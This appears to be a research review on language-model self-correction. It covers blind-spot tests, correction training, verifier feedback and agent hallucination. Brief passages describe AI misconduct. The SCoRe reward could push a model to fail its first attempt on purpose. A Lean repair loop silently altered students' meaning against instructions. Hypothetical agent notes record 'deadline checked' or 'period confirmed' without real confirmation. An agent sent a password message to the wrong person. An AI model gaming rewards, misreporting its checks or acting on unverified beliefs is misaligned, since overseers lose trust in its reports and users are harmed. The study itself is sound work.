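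There is less evidence on whether models can locate their errors. The closest test is in *Illusions of reflection*, where Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and could not copy an existing question. The researchers' software flagged the questions that failed, and each model had to work out why and try again.

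The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because models retried only the failed questions. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% repeated the same kind of fault, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Retrying with no advice worked about as well as following keywords or instructions the model had written for itself, though an explanation of the fault helped somewhat more. In one case, o4-mini wrongly reasoned that a riddle about lily pads was not in the existing test, then chose the same riddle again. The exact rates are uncertain because language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders.

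### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models leave errors uncorrected because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. In the "internal" version of the test, an error appears in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model can continue from there. In the "external" version, the same error appears in the user's message, and the model writes a reply.

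In Tsui's simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied answer is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own turn.

The blind spot is 1 − (internal accuracy ÷ external accuracy), where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. For example, a model that succeeds in 80% of external cases and 28.4% of internal ones has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average across 14 open models not trained as reasoning models was also 64.5%. The questions included trivial ones, school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and harder problems with mistakes that models had actually made. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

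Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words adds information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct the errors they fixed. However, every question in the test contained an error, so the 89.3% does not account for right answers that "Wait" might lead a model to change.

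The size of the gap also depends on the test's design. In the internal version, the answer can already look finished, so the model may naturally stop there, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui accepts that the test can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from that of where it appears in the conversation. A review prompt like the one in the law office's loop gives the model a new turn, which may make it easier for the model to correct its own errors.

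Moving errors into the user's message had a much smaller effect when models had made the errors naturally and left them uncorrected. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors after the move. The test can't show whether models missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they still failed to use it.

### Competing explanations

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the non-reasoning fine-tuning datasets examined, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

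Fine-tuning also helped the model recover from more internal errors, so the blind spot did not shrink only because the ratio's denominator fell. On the school mathematics problems, the original model's blind spot was 97.1%, which means it recovered from at most 2.9% of internal errors. After fine-tuning, it recovered from 36.3%. Nearly all the training examples came from subjects other than mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correction.

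Models may also miss their own errors because of how they represent the speaker. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's internal activations in the two versions of the test, then subtracted that average while the model processed an internal error. This generally led two small models to correct more errors, while a random change of the same size had little effect at moderate strengths. Training could have created this representation, so this explanation is compatible with the one about training data. But it doesn't explain the effect of "Wait", which barely changed the activations in that direction.

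Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. They use a quantity ρ to describe whether a disturbance in the model's internal state grows or fades as it writes, and argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" is then supposed to work if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, satisfies

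κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

But their proof derives the opposite inequality, with κ below that value. The stated condition also doesn't explain the experiments. When ρ is 1 or more, its right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot, but Tsui found that some words worked better than others.

Tao and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that a model reviewing its answer is mostly answering the question again. On their multiple-choice questions, four of the five models scored about the same whether they reviewed their first answer or started over, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it reviewed. They argue that without outside information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer.

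That argument does not always hold. With more computation, a model can work out what a question already implies, as models did when they reviewed their solutions to the logic puzzles. Tao and colleagues' table also shows a statistically significant gain from review for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events, although their text reports no such gain.

The explanations apply to different errors. Prompting the assistant to keep checking may be enough to correct an arithmetic slip such as "14 June 2026", but not an error about an amendment it has never learned.

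### Preference for its own work

A model that reviews its work also has to judge whether a replacement is better than the original. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Hong tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks as regular work at Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

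This is the most current evidence here and comes from realistic work, but it concerns choosing between two pieces of work rather than finding an error in one. Models also don't always defend their first attempt. In the word game described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced almost every first clue.

A model may favour its own work without knowing who produced it. The models that Tao and colleagues tested changed other annotators' answers more often than their own, even though the prompt attributed every answer to another annotator. This is probably because a model finds an answer convincing if it would give the same answer itself. An assistant that has learned only the three-year rule may prefer a memo that uses three years over a better one that uses two, whoever wrote them. Reviewing the memo in a fresh session would not remove that preference.

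### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of correction. In one version, STaR, they had the model attempt mathematics problems twice and kept only the cases where it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In another, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with separately generated right ones. They then developed a reinforcement-learning method, SCoRe.

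The table converts their results into the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ. No model received a hint about whether its first answer was right.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR, successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with unchanged right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
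| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with unchanged right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning fell short in two ways. When every STaR example showed a correction, the model kept changing right answers. Kumar and colleagues then added examples in which a right answer stayed the same. The STaR model changed fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and the Pair-SFT model stopped changing whether any answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with minor edits or none.

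The other problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As fine-tuning continued, the model became better at correcting the original mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones. Aviral Kumar told VentureBeat that such a model "might not have enough capabilities to detect its own mistakes".

An experiment with computer programs shows the same gap. After Pair-SFT, a model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The training had improved its ability to repair programs known to be faulty without teaching it when to change its own.

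In SCoRe, the model practises on its own current attempts, so the mistakes stay up to date. A program compares each answer with an answer key, or runs tests on code. The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second attempt also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the second attempt earns the following.

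| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Without the bonus, a right second answer gets the same reward whether it repeats a right first answer or corrects a wrong one. The bonus increases the reward for correction and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. But across both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 points, while two right answers score 2, so a model could in principle score higher by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong. The results show little sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy rose on mathematics and was only about one point lower on programs.

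Before using the bonus, Kumar and colleagues run a preliminary stage that rewards the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from the original model's. This stops the two attempts from becoming copies of each other, as they did under ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts. With both the preliminary stage and the bonus, second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than first attempts. The gain was 2.2 points without the preliminary stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

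SCoRe's clearest effect was to reduce the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones (γ), from 30.0% to 2.3%. The share of wrong answers it corrected (c) rose only from 9.7% to 14.5%. A version that Kumar and colleagues trained only on single attempts got 61.8% right on its first attempt, 2.6 points below the 64.4% that the SCoRe-trained model reached after two.

SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not when the model is in use. A law office would therefore need many closed cases with reliable answers, and the training still could not teach the assistant about legal amendments made after it. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so further rounds may work less well.

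### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often reconsider an answer before giving it to the user. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the outcome. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and a program checked each of those answers.

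When the models reflected on an answer before giving another, they left it unchanged more than 90% of the time. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A model should confirm a correct answer, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that the reflections corrected little. But Kang and colleagues count only what follows the first complete answer as reflection. If a model fixes a slip in its calculation before reaching an answer, they count the correction as part of its "first try".

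Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions with different amounts of reflection, while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on solutions that continued to the sixth answer were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on solutions cut off at the first. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 points from later corrections. They suggest that the longer solutions help because they show several ways of solving the same problem.

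The word "wait" often marks the start of such a reflection. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether the word signals an error. They gave OLMo-3, an open model, the start of a solution that was either correct or contained one planted arithmetic error, then checked whether "wait" appeared in the model's next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
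|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

"Wait" is therefore some evidence of an error, and it was stronger evidence after training. It is still unreliable when errors are rare. If one step in 20 were wrong and the rates after training applied to every step, only about 13% of the "waits" would follow an error.

Counting how often a model writes "wait" is also a poor way to measure what training has taught it, because a model may check its work without using the word. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that had undergone reinforcement learning without first learning to write "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 43 points, yet 17 of them still almost never used the word. But 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning did pick it up. This fits Tsui's finding that models learn the habit from training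 data, and it also shows that accuracy can rise substantially without it.

### Recovery from planted errors

Other experiments suggest that models correct themselves well while still writing. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for example by changing "1.5" to "15", and the original model continued from the altered text, which was presented as its own.

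| Model | School problems solved, no planted error | Solved after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of the planted errors, and Llama and Qwen recovered from many of them without special training in long reasoning. Tsui likewise found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. These results refute the claim that models cannot correct themselves without outside feedback. But the title of the paper by Silver and colleagues suggests more success than its data show. After a planted error, the models other than DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 61.6 points of accuracy on these problems.

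Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the altered text gives an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, while the problem gives 1.2. Llama 3.3 identified the conflict and corrected the rate. With a natural error, the model itself assigned the wrong text enough probability to generate it, and the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts it.

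This helps reconcile the good recovery rates with Kang and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models rarely overturn their first answer. By the time a model reaches an answer, it may already have corrected the slips it can detect. The remaining errors are ones it treats as correct, and further reflection tends to confirm them. Testing the law office's assistant by planting "14 June 2026" in its draft could therefore produce a good result that is only weak evidence of its ability to question the three-year rule.

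### What remains unmeasured in the newest models

None of these experiments separately measures how well models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra notice, locate and replace their errors. Tao and colleagues found that a review lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1%, but they report no separate rates for noticing and repairing errors. Epoch AI's result covers the newest models but measures which work they prefer.

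Outside researchers can't easily repeat the blind-spot test on the newest closed models, because most of them don't let users write text into the model's own turn. Kou and colleagues studied open models, and their reinforcement-learning results only cover models up to 32 billion parameters. The same rates may not apply to much larger models with different training.

Most of these tests use mathematics or programs, where a model can often recalculate the answer or test it against the question. A more informative test for legal work would give the newest models a mix of their own right and wrong answers about recently changed rules. Each model would have to say which answers were wrong, identify the faulty statement in each and supply the correct rule. The test would score each step separately and count the right answers the model rejected.

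## How much does outside feedback improve correction?

Outside feedback helps most when it shows both that an answer is wrong and where the error is. A crashed program's error message often does both. A search result or another model's opinion can be wrong, and a revision based on it may then make a correct answer wrong. Even the strictest checkers test only part of an answer. The table lists kinds of feedback from most to least conclusive.

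| Feedback | What enters the loop | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Program tests | Error messages and failed test cases | Crashes, and wrong output on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Logic solver | Solutions to a set of formal rules, or a report that none exist | Unreadable or contradictory rules | A wrong or missing rule |
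| Calculator or database | A computed value or a stored record | Wrong sums, records that do not exist | A correct sum or real record that does not fit the question |
| Retrieved documents | Passages of text | Claims that the text contradicts | Errors that the text shares |
| Another model | A verdict, often with reasons | Potentially any error | Errors that the second model also finds convincing |

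### Two designs from 2023

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave an agent several attempts at each task. An evaluator judged each attempt. After a failure, the agent wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and received that note on its next attempt.

The evaluator's signal depended on the task. In a text game about household chores, one version used a rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one, so those gains relied on oracle feedback. For programming tasks, the model wrote and ran up to six of its own tests.

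These self-written tests raised GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 80% to 91%, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on a similar set, MBPP. The loop stopped once a program passed its tests, and 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without the method. Written notes without tests lowered this to 52%, tests without notes left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%.

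*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) connected the model to outside tools. For factual questions, the model wrote Google queries and received up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, it wrote a program, and Python returned the program's result or an error message. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy, with results for a version that had no tool and a version that used an answer key to select only wrong answers for revision.

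| Questions | Tool | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool and answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (general knowledge) | Search | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Search | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Python | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | Python | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

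Search accounts for most of the gain on the factual questions, but Python added only one or two points over revising alone. Python can report that a program crashed, but if the program runs and prints 9 when the answer should be 12, the output doesn't show the mistake. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points when it revised its answers to a set of simple word problems, with or without Python.

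Gou and colleagues also used an online service to score texts for toxicity and asked the model to rewrite them. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text fell from 19% to 4%, but rose to 22% when the model revised without the scores. But the same service graded the final texts, so the model may partly have learned what that service penalises.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a formal language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the statement is proved as written, and otherwise the program reports where the proof failed.

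Telling a model only that its answer is wrong may not help it much. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes a model that was told only that its proof had failed and resubmitted it unchanged. In another case, the checker's message identified outdated syntax, and the model succeeded by updating the syntax while keeping its argument. Developers can also train models to use such messages. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) built 260,000 training examples from failed proofs and the checker's messages. After training on them, a model with only 4 billion parameters repaired proofs better than the strongest open model in the comparison.

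A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes both endpoints, reaches a maximum. If the Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

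Such mistakes are common. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean and used Lean's error messages to repair its translations. Lean accepted 198 of them as well-formed, but only 131 met the researchers' standard for preserving the meaning. Some repairs had removed the errors by changing the theorem.

This is especially a problem when the purpose is to find errors. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student's small slip prevented the translation from compiling, and the repair loop silently corrected the slip, although the prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

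A legal rule would pose the same difficulty. A proof checker would correctly confirm that, if the period is three years, the homeowner filed in time, but it would not check whether the period is three years.

### Program tests

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. After a failure, the model received its program and the raw error message. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP.

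The source of the tests probably explains much of the difference between the gains on MBPP and the loss in the Reflexion experiment. In the 2023 Reflexion experiment, GPT-4 had to write its own tests, whereas Arimbur used the benchmark's tests for both feedback and the final grade. A program that passed those tests counted as correct and was never revised, so the corruption rate had to be zero. A developer with equally complete tests could expect similar gains, but few new programs come with such tests.

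The type of error strongly affected the chance of repair. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses something it has not defined, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of failed assertions, in which the program runs but gives the wrong output. The message for a name error identifies the missing name, while a failed assertion gives little information about the cause.

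Later attempts also fixed a smaller share of failures. In Arimbur's counts, summed over the seven models, the first repair fixed 78 of 229 failed HumanEval programs, or 34%. The next three rounds fixed 14%, 12% and 4% of the programs that were still failing. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed all five attempts at one problem with the same type of error.

Some of the improvement would have come from trying again without any message. Arimbur had each of four models write five independent programs for each HumanEval problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the problems this way, compared with 76.8% through repair. Two larger models solved 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points more through repair, and the fourth did equally well both ways. The independent attempts used a higher temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the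 messages.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, used a harder set of 32 programming problems, those that four models had most often failed. They allowed up to ten attempts in each of two languages. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two.

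When a program gave a wrong output, the feedback included the failed input and the expected result. On one problem, o4-mini calculated a minimum cost of 122 instead of the correct 118. It widened the set of solutions it compared, failed a different test, widened the set again and passed every test on its third attempt.

Only about 35% of wrong outputs and 20% of time-limit failures led to a better program in the next round. These figures are generous, because Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row on one problem, although each version passed more than 99% of the tests. The feedback was to make the algorithm faster, with no indication of which part was slow. Zhang and Kothari call their feedback idealised, because error reports in ordinary software work are often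 ambiguous or incomplete.

### Logic programs and the model that approves them

A solver works out what follows from a set of formal rules. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models turn puzzles, planning tasks and reasoning questions into logic programs. The language they chose handles exceptions well, so it could express the rule that an owner has three years unless she discovered the damage on or after 1 January 2024. The solver ran each program and returned its solutions or an error. The model that wrote the program then either approved the result or revised the program.

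Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. The models averaged 51.3% when they answered directly, without writing programs, so most of the gain over direct answers came from revision.

The loop was much better at fixing syntax than meaning. Across the four reasoning models and three sets of puzzles, the number of final programs the solver could not read fell from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, probably because repairing the syntax exposed other faults. Programs with no solution were also hard to repair because the solver gave little indication of which rule was responsible.

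The solver could not judge whether its solution answered the original question, so the model had to decide. Ishay and Lee report a false-accept rate, which they define as the share of approved results that were wrong.

| Model | Results approved (of 1,000) | Wrong results among them | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 50 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 86 | 8.8% |
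| o4-mini | 958 | 119 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 938 | 130 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 667 | 249 | 37.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 approved the fewest results, but more than a third of those it approved were wrong. Its revisions also made good programs worse, lowering its accuracy from 71.0% to 55.3% on questions about whether a conclusion holds under at least one consistent reading of the rules.

### Calculators and databases

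A date calculator catches arithmetic errors but not the use of an outdated rule, as in the homeowner's case. Searching a database of judgments exposes invented cases, but not real ones that don't support the argument.

A failed search of a database is also weak evidence of an error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests a program that checks papers written by AI research agents by trying to trace their numbers to recorded entries. The program was strict and certified only 23% of the claims, but many of the others were traceable too. An agent that treated every uncertified number as wrong would revise many correct ones.

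### Retrieved documents

Retrieved text can supply a fact that the model lacks, but Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test should give the first answer access to that text too. In such a test by Gou and colleagues, ChatGPT used search for its first answers. Revising them with more searching raised accuracy on AmbigNQ from 52.0% to 60.4% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 39.1% to 37.9%.

Poor search results limit how well a model can check claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models judged claims using documents found by a simple word-matching search. Replacing these documents with passages selected by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. A leading closed model did worse with the retrieved documents than with the claim alone. For one set of claims, letting an agent search repeatedly worked better than a single search, but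 the agent was still far less accurate than with the right passages. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the arrangement of the evidence within the prompt also affects the result.

Misleading evidence can reduce accuracy more than missing evidence does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model judged 80% of English claims correctly when given sound evidence. Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers removed key evidence. When they altered the evidence instead, accuracy fell to 22% with subtle changes and 17% with heavier ones. The model may have read the altered text accurately and reached the wrong verdict because the text was false.

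Stronger models are also vulnerable to misleading outside feedback. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) measured how fabricated evidence affected models' ability to recognise misinformation. In the hardest condition, their accuracy fell by between 44% and 83% relative to its original level. The researchers sampled 800 cases in which GPT-5 had first recognised a false claim and then accepted it after reading the fabricated evidence.

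### Another model's opinion

A second model can comment on meaning and relevance, which calculators and tests cannot assess, but its verdict is less reliable. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether numbers in the agents' papers could be traced to their sources. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, or 36%. In all 19, the agent had attributed the number to the wrong source.

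Combining different checkers reduced these false accepts. On claims held back for testing, Claude and the strict program both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. However, together they accepted only 54% of all traceable claims, so a person would have to examine the rest.

A poor rule for combining verdicts can cancel the benefit of outside feedback. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a language model and a smaller model trained to compare texts each checked scientific and clinical claims. If their verdicts differed, the software changed the final verdict to "not enough evidence".

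| Language model | Wrong verdicts fixed | Right verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral | 77 | 178 |

Qwen3 had been right in more than three quarters of its disagreements with the smaller model, so overriding it every time would introduce more errors than it corrected. Agreement was more informative, since the two models were right about 91% of the claims they agreed on.

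### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose the law office's assistant drafts answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right. A checker passes 95% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones, which is close to Claude's record on the traceable numbers. It therefore accepts 76 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 = 92.7%

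The checker rejects the other 18 drafts, of which 4 are right and 14 wrong, and the assistant tries those questions again. If each new draft still has an 80% chance of being right, more rounds increase the number of accepted answers, but the share of them that are right stays at 92.7%.

The outcome is worse if the assistant keeps making the same error. Suppose it always answers 80 of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the other 20, and the checker is a model whose verdict can vary between runs. The second round then starts with 4 right drafts and 14 wrong ones. On average the checker accepts 3.8 of the right ones and 4.2 of the wrong ones, so slightly more than half of the newly accepted answers are wrong.

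| Rounds | Accepted answers, fresh drafts | Share right | Accepted answers, same errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 92.7% | 82.0 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 96.8 | 92.7% | 90.0 | 88.7% |
| 3 | 99.4 | 92.7% | 93.1 | 85.9% |
| No limit | 100 | 92.7% | 100 | 80.0% |

With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts every repeated error and so provides no benefit. A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same draft, such as a date calculator, would avoid this decline, but further attempts would not produce an accepted answer to any of the 18 questions.

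In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied repeated sampling of programs checked by unit tests. If the tests sometimes pass a faulty program, they limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, regardless of computing power. When the researchers counted the harm from faulty programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that a weaker model could not match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt by trying more often.

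In the law office, the assistant may just reword its three-year answer if the user says only that the draft is wrong. Telling it that the legislature amended the period in 2024 gives it information it can use to change the answer.

### Judgments without a quick check

Programming suits outside feedback because a test can run in seconds and return a definite result. Many professional decisions have no equivalent.

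The homeowner might ask the court for an extension, and the lawyers would need to judge whether her reasons are good enough. Earlier rulings offer some guidance, but the answer cannot be calculated, and two competent lawyers may disagree. If the lawyers advise her not to apply, no court will rule on the question, so they will not find out whether the advice was right.

Results can also be hard to interpret when they arrive. A patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis because the illness would have passed anyway. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the mistakes in its records are mainly loans it approved that were not repaid.

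An agent loop can still check parts of such a decision. In the homeowner's case, software could verify the dates, confirm that each cited ruling exists and compare quotations with the original text. But a person or another model would have to judge whether her reasons justify an extension, and neither gives the quick, definite answer that a program test does.

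## What happened when self-correcting agents were tested on specialised tasks?

When researchers had GPT-4o review its answers to medical questions, its accuracy rose by one percentage point on one test and fell by nearly two points on another. Some other specialised systems improved much more, but most also had other help, such as a compiler, extra documents or special training. Few studies compare the same system with and without revision, which is the comparison needed to tell whether revision helped.

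### How a false belief spreads through a loop

When an agent works in a loop, a false belief can enter its plan, its next tool call and its notes, and the agent then treats it as fact in later steps. Suppose the homeowner's assistant starts with the wrong time limit, "three years". It enters that figure into a date calculator, gets 14 May 2027 and saves "deadline checked" in its notes. The calculator worked correctly, so the false deadline now seems to be supported by a tool.

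Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations into five types by the part of the loop where they arise. In the law office, these types could look like this.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The assistant plans to calculate the deadline before finding out which version of the statute applies. |
| Execution | It calls a court-records tool that the office does not have. |
| Perception | It reads a page about commercial leases as a page about building damage. |
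| Memorisation | It saves "period confirmed" although no search confirmed it. |
| Communication | It passes the wrong period to a second agent, which writes to the homeowner. |

More steps give an agent more chances to go wrong, as in the earlier calculation with ten dependent steps, but a false belief can also make it harder for the agent to recover. Lin and colleagues write the observation after an action as oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ), where sₜ₊₁ is the environment's true new state, bₜ is the agent's belief state and aₜ is the action. Because the observation depends partly on the belief, a false belief can distort how the agent reads the result that should have corrected it. An assistant working from "three years" might find the amendment but mistake it for a rule about another kind of claim.

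In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose hallucinated actions. They ran agents on simulated websites, office systems and software projects, and saved the full prompt at moments when a hallucination was likely. They then gave each model the same saved prompts and had another model judge the action it chose next. In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its attempt to open Mark Johnson's chat failed, so the screen still showed Mike Chen's. The agent acted as if the right chat had opened and sent Mike the message meant for Mark.

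| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| The screen did not change as expected | 39% | 21% | 27% |
| The history shows repeated actions | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| The history shows errors | 31% | 19% | 33% |
| A pop-up appears | 0% | 15% | 2% |
| All situations | 34% | 29% | 31% |

The two rows about the history matter most for self-correction, because in those cases the prompt already showed that the agent was repeating itself or that an action had failed. The models still hallucinated in 19% to 35% of them. The researchers selected situations where errors were likely, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. All three models are also well over a year old, and the judging model agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 160 cases.

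To repair a run, an agent has to find where it first went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right final answer. For the homeowner, that would be the search that returned the outdated handbook page, not the calculation based on it. The researchers gave 13 models the records of 693 agent runs, of which 443 had ended in a hallucinated answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's rate fell from 40.3% in runs of up to five steps to 23.9% in runs of eleven or more. Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to trace, and the five closed models traced 11.6% of them on average.

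The set was harder than a random sample because Liu and colleagues had removed every run on which four judging models fully agreed. Human annotators initially agreed on which step was responsible in 78% of cases. Even so, the low scores suggest that an agent may often revise its conclusion while leaving the original error in its notes.

### Medical questions with and without a review

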